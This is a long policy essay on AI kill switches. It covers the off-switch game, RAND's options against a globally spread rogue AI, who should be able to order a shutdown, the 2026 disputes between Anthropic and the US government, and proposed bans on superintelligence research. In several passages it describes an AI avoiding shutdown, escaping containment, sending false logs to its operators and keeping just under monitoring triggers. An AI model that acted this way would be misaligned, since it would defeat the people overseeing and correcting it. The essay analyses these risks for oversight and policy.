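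But people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e*, which simplifies to 6 − 14*e*. With a 10 percent error rate, waiting is worth 4.6. Its value falls to 0 when *e* is 3/7, or about 43 percent, and above that the robot does better to switch itself off.

The 43 percent tolerance shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. This table keeps the payoffs the same and changes only the chance that the action is good.

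| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which waiting is no longer best | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | Acts |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts |

A robot that is 99 percent sure its action is right will bypass a human who errs more than about 2 percent of the time. That is sensible if its confidence is justified, but an overconfident robot will ignore the off switch in the cases where people need it.

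A fixed error rate is a simplification. The original paper assumes that people err less when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, the human in the example would wrongly block the good action 12 percent of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 2 percent of the time, and waiting would be worth about 5.1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises as typically unrealistic both this formula and the original paper's bell curve for the robot's beliefs, and extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors.

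More serious criticisms concern the game's assumptions that the robot already aims to benefit the human and has a realistic sense of its own ignorance. No developer knows how to produce both properties reliably, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The game is therefore better evidence about what developers should aim for than about how today's models will behave.

A robot so uncertain that it asks permission for everything is safe but not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. A company selling agents that work alone for hours has a commercial reason to make them ask less often.

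In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. The paper acknowledges that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the human knows the true value of the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption, and the robot may then avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, an agent may have read a log showing that a risky-looking repair is safe, while its supervisor has not. If the agent cannot pass on what it knows, it may expect the supervisor to block a good action and so avoid shutdown. Agents that read thousands of files an hour will often know things that their supervisors don't.

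Other researchers have tried to make a system indifferent to shutdown, so that it gains nothing by preventing it. But an indifferent system has no reason to protect the switch either, and might break it while doing something else.

Until someone solves these problems, developers should build switches that do not depend on the model's cooperation. A model runs only while chips process its weights, so staff can stop it by ending the program that runs it. The model could interfere only through access it already had.

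### Last resorts

Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke told IT Brew that asking for a universal AI off switch is like asking whether anyone can shut down the internet globally. The research institute RAND has examined a global internet shutdown. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes that a rogue system has spread around the world or soon will, can survive without human maintainers, and threatens people on a huge scale. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

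Shutting down the internet could stop copies of the system from spreading or coordinating. One way is to attack routing, the process that directs traffic between networks. Large backbone networks announce which addresses they can reach, and if nearly all of them withdrew those announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the American government would have to control all the companies that run these networks at the same time, and most are probably based abroad.

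The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Governments could also disconnect the hardware. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points, where networks meet, and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, though satellites and private links would still carry some. None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI, so people would have to search for them without the internet, while payments, traffic control and emergency services were failing.

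A second option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be particularly well shielded. The attack could therefore destroy the power grid that people depend on while leaving many of the AI's chips intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

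Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work, though they are highly speculative. One kind would copy itself across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another would search for the rogue system and delete it. This second kind could use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power. But a tool with enough freedom to succeed might itself escape control, and restricting it enough to keep it safe might make it fail.

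Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a system that has already spread worldwide, and that prevention and advance planning matter most. His study is exploratory and rests on no experiments, but its pessimism is convincing for the extreme scenario he considers. He says much less about the first hours after an escape, when there might be only a few copies. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks they would be better whenever responders can identify the target. Responders would need to know whom to call at each large cloud company and network operator, and those people would need the authority to disconnect a customer at once. Governments could arrange and rehearse this now, at a tiny fraction of the cost of switching off the internet.

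## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and when?

Someone has to decide whether a system is dangerous enough to stop, usually before the facts are clear. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that lawmakers are demanding kill switches although it is dangerously unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They note that six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk of AI someday destroying humanity. Frightened voters may push officials to act before anyone has settled these questions.

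### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Suppose a shutdown costs *C* and a catastrophe would cost *L*. The catastrophe has probability *p* if nobody acts, and the shutdown averts it with probability *q*. Acting prevents an expected loss of *p* × *q* × *L*, so an official should order the shutdown when

*p* > *C* / (*qL*)

If *C* is $1 billion, *L* is $1 trillion and *q* is 0.5, the limit is 0.2 percent. At that limit, officials would order 500 shutdowns for every real catastrophe. The shutdowns would cost $500 billion and have an even chance of preventing a $1 trillion loss, so costs and benefits would balance. But 499 of the 500 would be unnecessary, and if officials could lose their jobs over any false alarm, they would soon stop following the rule.

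For extinction, the answer depends almost entirely on how one values *L*. Valuing it at thirty years of world output, at about $110 trillion a year, would put the limit at about 1 in 1.65 million. American agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million when assessing safety rules. Multiplying that by 8 billion people gives about $100 quadrillion, which lowers the limit to 1 in 50 million. Some philosophers also count all the future people who would otherwise have lived, which could make *L* so large that even a very slight suspicion would justify a shutdown. Others object that people who never exist lose nothing, or that the $13 million figure, which is based on what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, makes no sense when applied to everyone at once.

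A law should require evidence of a specific danger, such as a model trying to copy its own weights, before anyone calculates the expected loss from leaving a system running. No test can measure the very small probabilities used in that calculation, and without the evidence requirement an official could justify any shutdown order by assuming a large enough loss.

The other figures change with use. After several false alarms, customers may move to a less careful developer or to downloaded weights that nobody can switch off, and staff may hesitate over the next alarm. If *C* rose to $3 billion and *q* fell to 0.25, the limit would rise sixfold to 1.2 percent. Rehearsals lower *C*, because customers who have practised working without a model lose less when it is shut down. Delay lowers *q*, since a model may spread while officials wait for better evidence.

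### What a sudden cut-off does

A software accident gives some idea of *C*. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. At that cost, the limit in the example would be about 1.1 percent.

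The damage from losing an AI model would depend on how much work people had handed over to it. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records can go back to the slower work of reading them. But if AI agents have managed its beds and drug orders for two years, it may have no staff left who know how to do it. The Indian Express says that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected, so an abrupt shutdown could cause problems well beyond the system officials meant to stop.

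Customers can often change models quickly. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen describes switching from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to another American company, and finally to a Chinese model. He warns that the software around a rogue agent could do the same. But switching also gives lawful businesses a cheap backup, as long as the other developers have spare capacity. Suppose three developers handle 50, 30 and 20 percent of demand, and each could take on a fifth more work than it has. If the largest shut down, the other two could absorb only a fifth of its customers' work, and somebody would have to give hospitals priority.

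Switching to an earlier version of the same model avoids the shortage because the developer can run it on the same chips. This works if the new model is the danger, but not if an agent has taken over the servers.

Officials can also reduce the damage by shutting down less. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) advise them to look for the least disruptive measure that would halt the incident, such as blocking one network address or disconnecting one chip instead of a whole data centre. Suppose that disabling one of a model's abilities would cost $50 million and have a 30 percent chance of averting the $1 trillion catastrophe. This would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.017 percent. A full shutdown would cost another $950 million and raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, so it would be the better choice only above 0.475 percent. Having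 the milder option lets officials act much earlier, but it also raises the probability needed to justify a full shutdown.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, only partly accounts for those who depend on a model that is shut down. DHS would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules about what switches must do, but an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to the incident. Congress should also require emergency orders to take into account who depends on the model.

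### The candidates

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Incentives | Openness to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Minutes | The best | Bears the cost of a shutdown but only part of a catastrophe | Low, though it may do nothing |
| A minister | Hours | Depends on advisers and companies | Fears blame, and may want to favour or punish a company | High |
| An independent agency | Hours, with staff on duty | Good, if its staff work inside the companies | Less political, but may grow close to the industry | Moderate |
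| A court | Days to months | What the two sides present | Little stake in the result | Low |
| An automatic rule | Seconds | Only what it measures | None | Low, unless someone can trip or change it |
| An international body | Days at best | What governments share | Members protect their own companies | Members could use it against rivals |

The developer should have the first chance to act because it is the fastest and knows the most. But it has less to lose than society does. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so if it bears the whole $1 billion cost of the shutdown, its limit is 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent. Michael Vermeer of RAND also says, in an interview with Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a company's incentives are against using a switch even when it would be trivial to build.

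Adam Thierer warned in Reason that companies may do only what a mandate requires, and he calls the likely result a "false baseline of safety". The article cites commercial drones as a warning. The United States required years of approvals, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market.

The bill's supporters reply that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down a system that slips out of human control, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the bill a commonsense safeguard. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, adds in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony.

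The supporters have the stronger argument. Thierer raises a good objection to rules that prescribe paperwork, but a duty to stop a model within a set time, tested by unannounced drills, would leave companies free to do better. The drone comparison is weak because drone operators needed approval to fly, whereas a developer with a working shutdown switch could still release its model without it.

Thierer's other objection is harder to answer. He considers a government switch over any information system extraordinarily dangerous if officials abuse it, and he raises the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because of similar worries. Two disputes between Anthropic and the American government in 2026 show that the danger is real.

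### The export controls of June 2026

The American and British governments both reviewed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before its release on June 9, according to the think tank CEPA. Amazon researchers then found a way past its safeguards that let the model identify software flaws and show how to exploit them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release.

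On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access within hours. The department lifted the controls later in June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

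The government got two frontier models taken offline worldwide in an evening, without a kill-switch law, but it is unclear whether it should have done so. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

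If Sacks was right, this was a case in which the state has to overrule a developer, but on Anthropic's account the state removed a product over a trivial fault. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time. That secrecy also left other companies unsure whether they could face a similar order. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that all software has vulnerabilities and asks whether the government can now switch off an American model whenever somebody reports one.

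The order was also poorly matched to the danger. Officials were worried about hacking, but export law works by nationality, so the order cut off access to all of the model's abilities for foreigners and, in practice, for everybody. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes critics who complained that defenders had lost the best models. Disabling only the model's hacking abilities would have been far less disruptive, if Anthropic could have done it reliably.

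The legal basis was plausible but uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used a letter that imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. He doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary review system and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism, but the government used such a power on Anthropic without that protection.

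### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The other dispute began earlier, when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. On February 27, President Trump used a social media post to order all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then posted that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Neither post cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) note in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. Formal designations under two statutes followed in March, keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Other customers could still use it.

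One of the statutes already contains most of the protections a careful drafter would put into a kill-switch law. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that the head of an agency must find in writing that the action is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must first give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, and the supplier can go to court within 60 days. But the agency can delay the notice if its head decides that national security urgently requires action.

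The court relied on that exception when it upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court excused the lack of earlier process because of the Iran War, which began within days of the dispute. The law firm notes that the government kept using Claude after declaring it a risk. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, and not to punish Anthropic for its public statements. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that the other designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

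Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

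Good wording therefore gives a company little protection if the official who wants to act also decides whether the matter is urgent. The courts took five to seven months to rule, and a small developer might not survive a shutdown that long.

The ruling also creates a problem for kill-switch laws. The majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A shutdown switch gives a developer even more control over its model. DHS could therefore require a developer to keep a switch, and the Pentagon could then treat that switch as a reason to exclude the developer. Congress could prevent this by stating that a legally required switch is not evidence of a supply-chain risk.

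### Fixed triggers

Stock exchanges avoid much of this argument by fixing the trigger in advance. Except near the end of the day, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, they close for the day. The levels are public, no official has to accuse a company of anything, and trading resumes automatically after the shorter halts. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, these "circuit breakers" stopped trading on four days, each time at the first level.

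A badly chosen shutdown trigger can worsen the problem it is meant to contain. In January 2016, China introduced stock market circuit breakers at 5 and 7 percent. Many traders apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices towards the limit, and the exchanges closed early on two of the first four trading days. Regulators suspended the rule that week.

For AI, the trigger would have to be something a computer can measure, such as outgoing traffic above a cap, a monitor that stops reporting, or an agent connecting to a computer outside its test. These are indirect signs, because nothing measures loss of control directly. A capable agent could stay just below a limit it had discovered, and an attacker could exceed the limit to take a hospital's service offline.

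Fixed triggers are therefore best for short pauses that staff can easily reverse. Suppose that pausing one group of agents for an hour costs $10,000 and has an even chance of preventing a break-in that would do $100 million of damage. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1 in 5,000. A fixed trigger would have suited OpenAI's test in July, because nobody would have had to work out what the agents intended before stopping them.

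Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a stricter version of licensed chips in his interview with Hall. Each data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute, so even a brief network fault could halt lawful work. The scheme carries the same risk of abuse as any remote switch in the chips.

### Dividing the authority

Developers and automatic rules can handle the first minutes of an incident. If a developer refuses to act, an independent agency with evaluators inside the company should be able to order the least disruptive measure that would work, lasting perhaps 72 hours. The agency should publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers. A minister could ask the agency to act but should not be able to issue an order unless the agency has made a finding of fact.

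An agency with the power to order a shutdown might hesitate too long. In March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, when most other major regulators had already done so. Agency staff who worked inside AI companies could become just as reluctant to act, which is a reason to set some shutdown triggers in advance.

After the 72 hours, the agency would have to persuade a judge that the danger continued, and each extension would need fresh evidence. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* recommends similar limits on state governors. Under its proposal, an independent technical body would have to confirm the emergency, and the governor's powers would lapse unless the legislature approved them within a short period, such as 14 days. According to the article, several states limited emergency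 powers only after governors had used them in the pandemic, by which time the question had become partisan. Legislative approval makes sense for sweeping powers over a whole state, but a judge who can question experts in private is a better check on an order against one model.

No international body has the authority to order an AI shutdown. Even in nuclear matters, the International Atomic Energy Agency can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a response. Not all national governments want a shutdown switch. The British government rejected calls for one in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

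Whoever gives the order also needs someone able to carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a mid-sized firm has built on a licensed model and runs in a rented data centre. The model's original developer cannot reach the agent, which sends the firm false logs. The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and that if the companies did not cooperate, the realistic route would be a court order. Even then, backup generators might keep the agent running, as they kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. A law could prepare for such a case by keeping a judge on call and requiring data centres to name someone who can disconnect a customer at any hour and to cut backup power too when a court orders it.

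## Which research would be limited, and where would the line be drawn?

Limits on research would prevent some models, or the methods for building them, from being developed, whereas a shutdown order can stop only an existing model. The table lists the proposals from narrowest to broadest.

| Limit | What it would stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on named capabilities | Models that can help design weapons, copy themselves without permission or subvert a shutdown | These abilities come from ordinary general skill |
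| Limit on automated AI research | AI systems doing the work of improving AI | Coding assistants already do some of this work |
| Permission for risky experiments | Dangerous tests without an approved plan | Someone has to list the dangerous tests |
| Pause on frontier training | Training above a compute threshold, for a time | The law has to define when the pause ends |
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that surpass people in most domains | Nobody can measure this before training |
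| Limits on algorithms | Inventing or publishing more efficient methods | They reach cheap, ordinary science |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, combines the first five. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a UK bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI.

### Dangerous abilities

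The Act would prohibit any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The ban would also cover internal deployment.

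Bans of this kind would restrict more systems than they appear to, because they would apply to what a system can do, and most of the listed abilities are by-products of general skill. Hardly any useful product needs to help with a nerve agent, but a model that can write persuasive advertisements can also lie persuasively, and an agent that can install software can also copy files. Only permission distinguishes a routine backup from an escape. Read literally, a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover almost every chatbot on sale. Lawmakers could avoid this by regulating behaviour and access instead. For example, they could require developers to show that an agent does not deceive its supervisors in tests and cannot access its own weights.

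Help with weapons is easier to define, because testers can compare novices who use the model with novices who don't, but the results can still be ambiguous. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a simulated task without the model, and 20 of 100 complete it with the model. The 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement runs from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. A regulator could reasonably delay a release because of that result, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove a crime with it.

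### Automated AI research

Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Reason points out that the bill uses that term once and never defines it. The operative wording bans a system that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors wrote in their announcement, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that description is accurate, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use.

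"Greatly" is hard to define because automation affects research unevenly. Suppose AI does some research tasks ten times as fast as people and cannot do the rest. If AI can do a share *s* of the work, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/10) times as fast.

| Share of the work AI can do | Overall speed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

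Automating the first half of the work less than doubles the pace, while automating the last fifth nearly triples it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before would fit the early part of this table, though the real process is messier. A regulator that waited until the acceleration was obviously large might have little time to respond.

The formula also suggests a more workable limit. If the law reserved certain steps for people, such as choosing the next large training run and reviewing the results of the last one, those steps would limit how much AI could speed up a project. If they made up 20 percent of the original work, even infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than five times as fast. Companies could still use coding assistants, and inspectors could check whether people had carried out the reserved steps. But a reviewer who approves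 everything in a minute would not slow the project down, so the law would have to set a minimum standard for reviews.

Reason reports that Casar now wants a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement alone and thinks it might attract Republicans. Such a bill would still need a better definition than the one in the Act.

### Experiments that need permission

Once its pause ended, the Act would require developers to submit plans before developing a new model and get approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call. These requirements are a poor match for the main incidents of 2026, which all began when developers or testers gave existing models hacking exercises.

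A rule about experiments would cover those cases. A lab would need permission before it gave agents hacking tools on a network with any route to the internet, trained a model to evade monitors, or let an agent change the code that trains its successor. The reviewer would check the containment first, which is much easier than forecasting what a model will be able to do. To avoid delaying hundreds of similar tests a year, the regulator could approve a standard set-up once and let labs reuse it. The requirement should also apply to public bodies, since the UK's AI Security Institute also lost control of agents in its tests.

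Past events support this limit more strongly than the other five. It would do little about a model that was dangerous no matter how carefully its developer tested it.

### Pausing frontier training

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the Act's pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

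The sponsors present the pause as a way to hold companies to their promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely.

The Act's threshold is lower than it sounds. An open letter in 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the Act would stop companies from training a model with half that much computation three years later. The data centre moratorium act is blunter and would prohibit building new AI data centres, whatever their owners planned to run in them.

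"Fully staffed" is a poor condition for ending a pause. Government departments always have vacancies, and a hostile administration could prolong the pause by not hiring or cut it short by declaring a small office fully staffed. A fixed date that Congress could extend would be clearer.

The pause also needs an exception for repairs. If "development" includes further training of a finished model, a company that discovered a way around the model's safeguards could not retrain it to fix the flaw.

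Research could continue during a pause on large training runs, and algorithms would keep improving. At the recent pace of progress, lawful runs just under the threshold would match today's runs of 10^26 operations in little more than a year. That pace would probably slow, because researchers need large experiments to find out which improvements work at scale.

### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a widely supported statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, whereas the Act's ban is permanent.

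Neither text is of much use without a workable definition, and the sponsors have already changed theirs. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of September 3, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By that standard, companies were selling superintelligence in 2025. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects on which its creators estimated that experts would score about 89.8 percent. Answering exam questions is a task, so it fits the summary's wording, although a defender could reply that passing exams is not the same as doing a job.

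The version released on September 23 instead covers AI that "exceeds" people "across most domains". The change helps, though it leaves open which people the law has in mind. Suppose evaluators compare a model with people in 100 kinds of intellectual work and get these invented results:

| Compared with | Model does better in | "A broad range" | "Most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 85 | Banned | Banned |
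| A qualified professional | 40 | Probably banned | Allowed |
| The best person in the field | 10 | Arguable | Allowed |

Whether a model is legal under the newer wording depends on whom it is compared with. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct the day after its release. That puts AI at the level of the best people in at least one field, but doesn't show that it has reached that level in most fields. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, then wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If the comparison is with an average adult, a court could find that today's models already qualify. The bill should name the comparison group and let the new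 department publish the list of domains, so that companies know where the line is before anyone is prosecuted.

The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This describes the fear accurately, but no one can safely test for this ability, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser ones, such as evading monitors or continuing to run on stolen computers.

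Individuals who violate the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines as forced dissolution. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that violators could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, and that the department could order a dangerous system taken offline, modified or disabled. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, although nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

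Because the Act covers possession, people who had downloaded an open-weight model could be in possession of a banned system once someone discovered a listed trait in it. The prison terms apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. A developer training any new frontier model knows that it may have one of the six traits, so the threat of prison would extend to much ordinary development.

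The bill still has support inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who backs a kill-switch law, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

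### Better algorithms

The Act would let researchers invent cheaper ways of training models, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict such work. They accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a cap on training compute fails without it, because models become more capable through better methods as well as more chips.

Scher and colleagues are also concerned about single discoveries, which can be worth years of steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold. After another discovery of that size, a training run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes 7.2 × 10^24 today. That is more than the roughly 4 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from 2025. An approach other than deep learning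 might need so little computing power that monitoring chips would be useless. Governments would get little warning of either kind of discovery.

The treaty treats research in three ways:

- **Banned:** work that advances general AI towards superintelligence, and work that would undermine the treaty's verification, which would presumably include better methods for training across scattered chips.
- **Supervised:** training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Inspectors would treat any unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research.
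- **Free:** building narrow applications such as self-driving cars, using existing models, and training below 10^22 operations, provided that the work does not amount to banned research.

An international technical body would coordinate the restrictions under an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could change the rules without consulting every signatory, so it could respond quickly to new methods. This arrangement would also let two governments decide what computer scientists everywhere may study. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, and their proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor these people.

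A government could restrict only the publication of new methods. This would be less intrusive than banning the research itself, and it would keep efficient techniques from spreading to everyone with a few hundred chips. But large companies already keep their best methods secret, so the rule would mostly restrict universities and small firms while the leading developers continued as before. Outsiders would also find it harder to check claims about safety.

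### Four borderline projects

Definitions are easiest to judge when applied to projects their drafters may not have considered. The table below lists four such projects. Its verdicts are interpretations of the published wording, not official rulings.

| Project | The Act's listed traits | The Act's pause | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method that needs 30 percent less compute | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
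| An interpretability tool that also speeds up training | Probably allowed | Allowed | Up to the technical body |
| A narrow protein model | Banned if it could help design a biological weapon | Allowed | Needs an exception |
| A safety study that trains a deceptive model | Banned, read literally | Allowed | Probably allowed |

**The efficient method.** A university team tests its idea in runs of 10^21 operations, which cost about $1,400 each. Every run is far below the treaty's lowest threshold, yet this is the research the treaty is most meant to stop, because the result would work at any scale. Five independent savings of 30 percent would cut the compute needed about sixfold (0.7^5 is roughly 0.17), as much as a year of recent progress. Under the Act, the team could publish the method, and frontier companies could use it as soon as the pause ended. The Act would restrict this research only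 if an AI system had invented the method, since that system might then have the capacity to automate AI research.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, partly in the hope of catching deception that doesn't show in its answers. Suppose their tool also shows which parts of a network contribute nothing, and removing those parts saves a fifth of the training compute. The same discovery would improve safety and speed up AI development, so the team could not publish one benefit and withhold the other. The technical body could let approved safety teams use the tool in secure facilities. But it would have to judge each application before anyone knew what the research would find, and a cautious official would refuse many harmless projects.

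ESM3, a model released by EvolutionaryScale in 2024, generates new proteins and took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. That is just over the treaty's limit, so its developers would need a medical exception, which the draft allows for. The Act's pause starts at ten times the treaty's limit, so ESM3 would be small enough, but the Act's weapons trait is an obstacle because a model that designs useful enzymes may also help to design toxins. A lawyer could argue that such a narrow model could never "lead to" superintelligence and so has no precursor trait, whatever else it can do. Congress should settle that in the text. The developer could also reduce the danger by excluding data on the most dangerous viruses and toxins from training.

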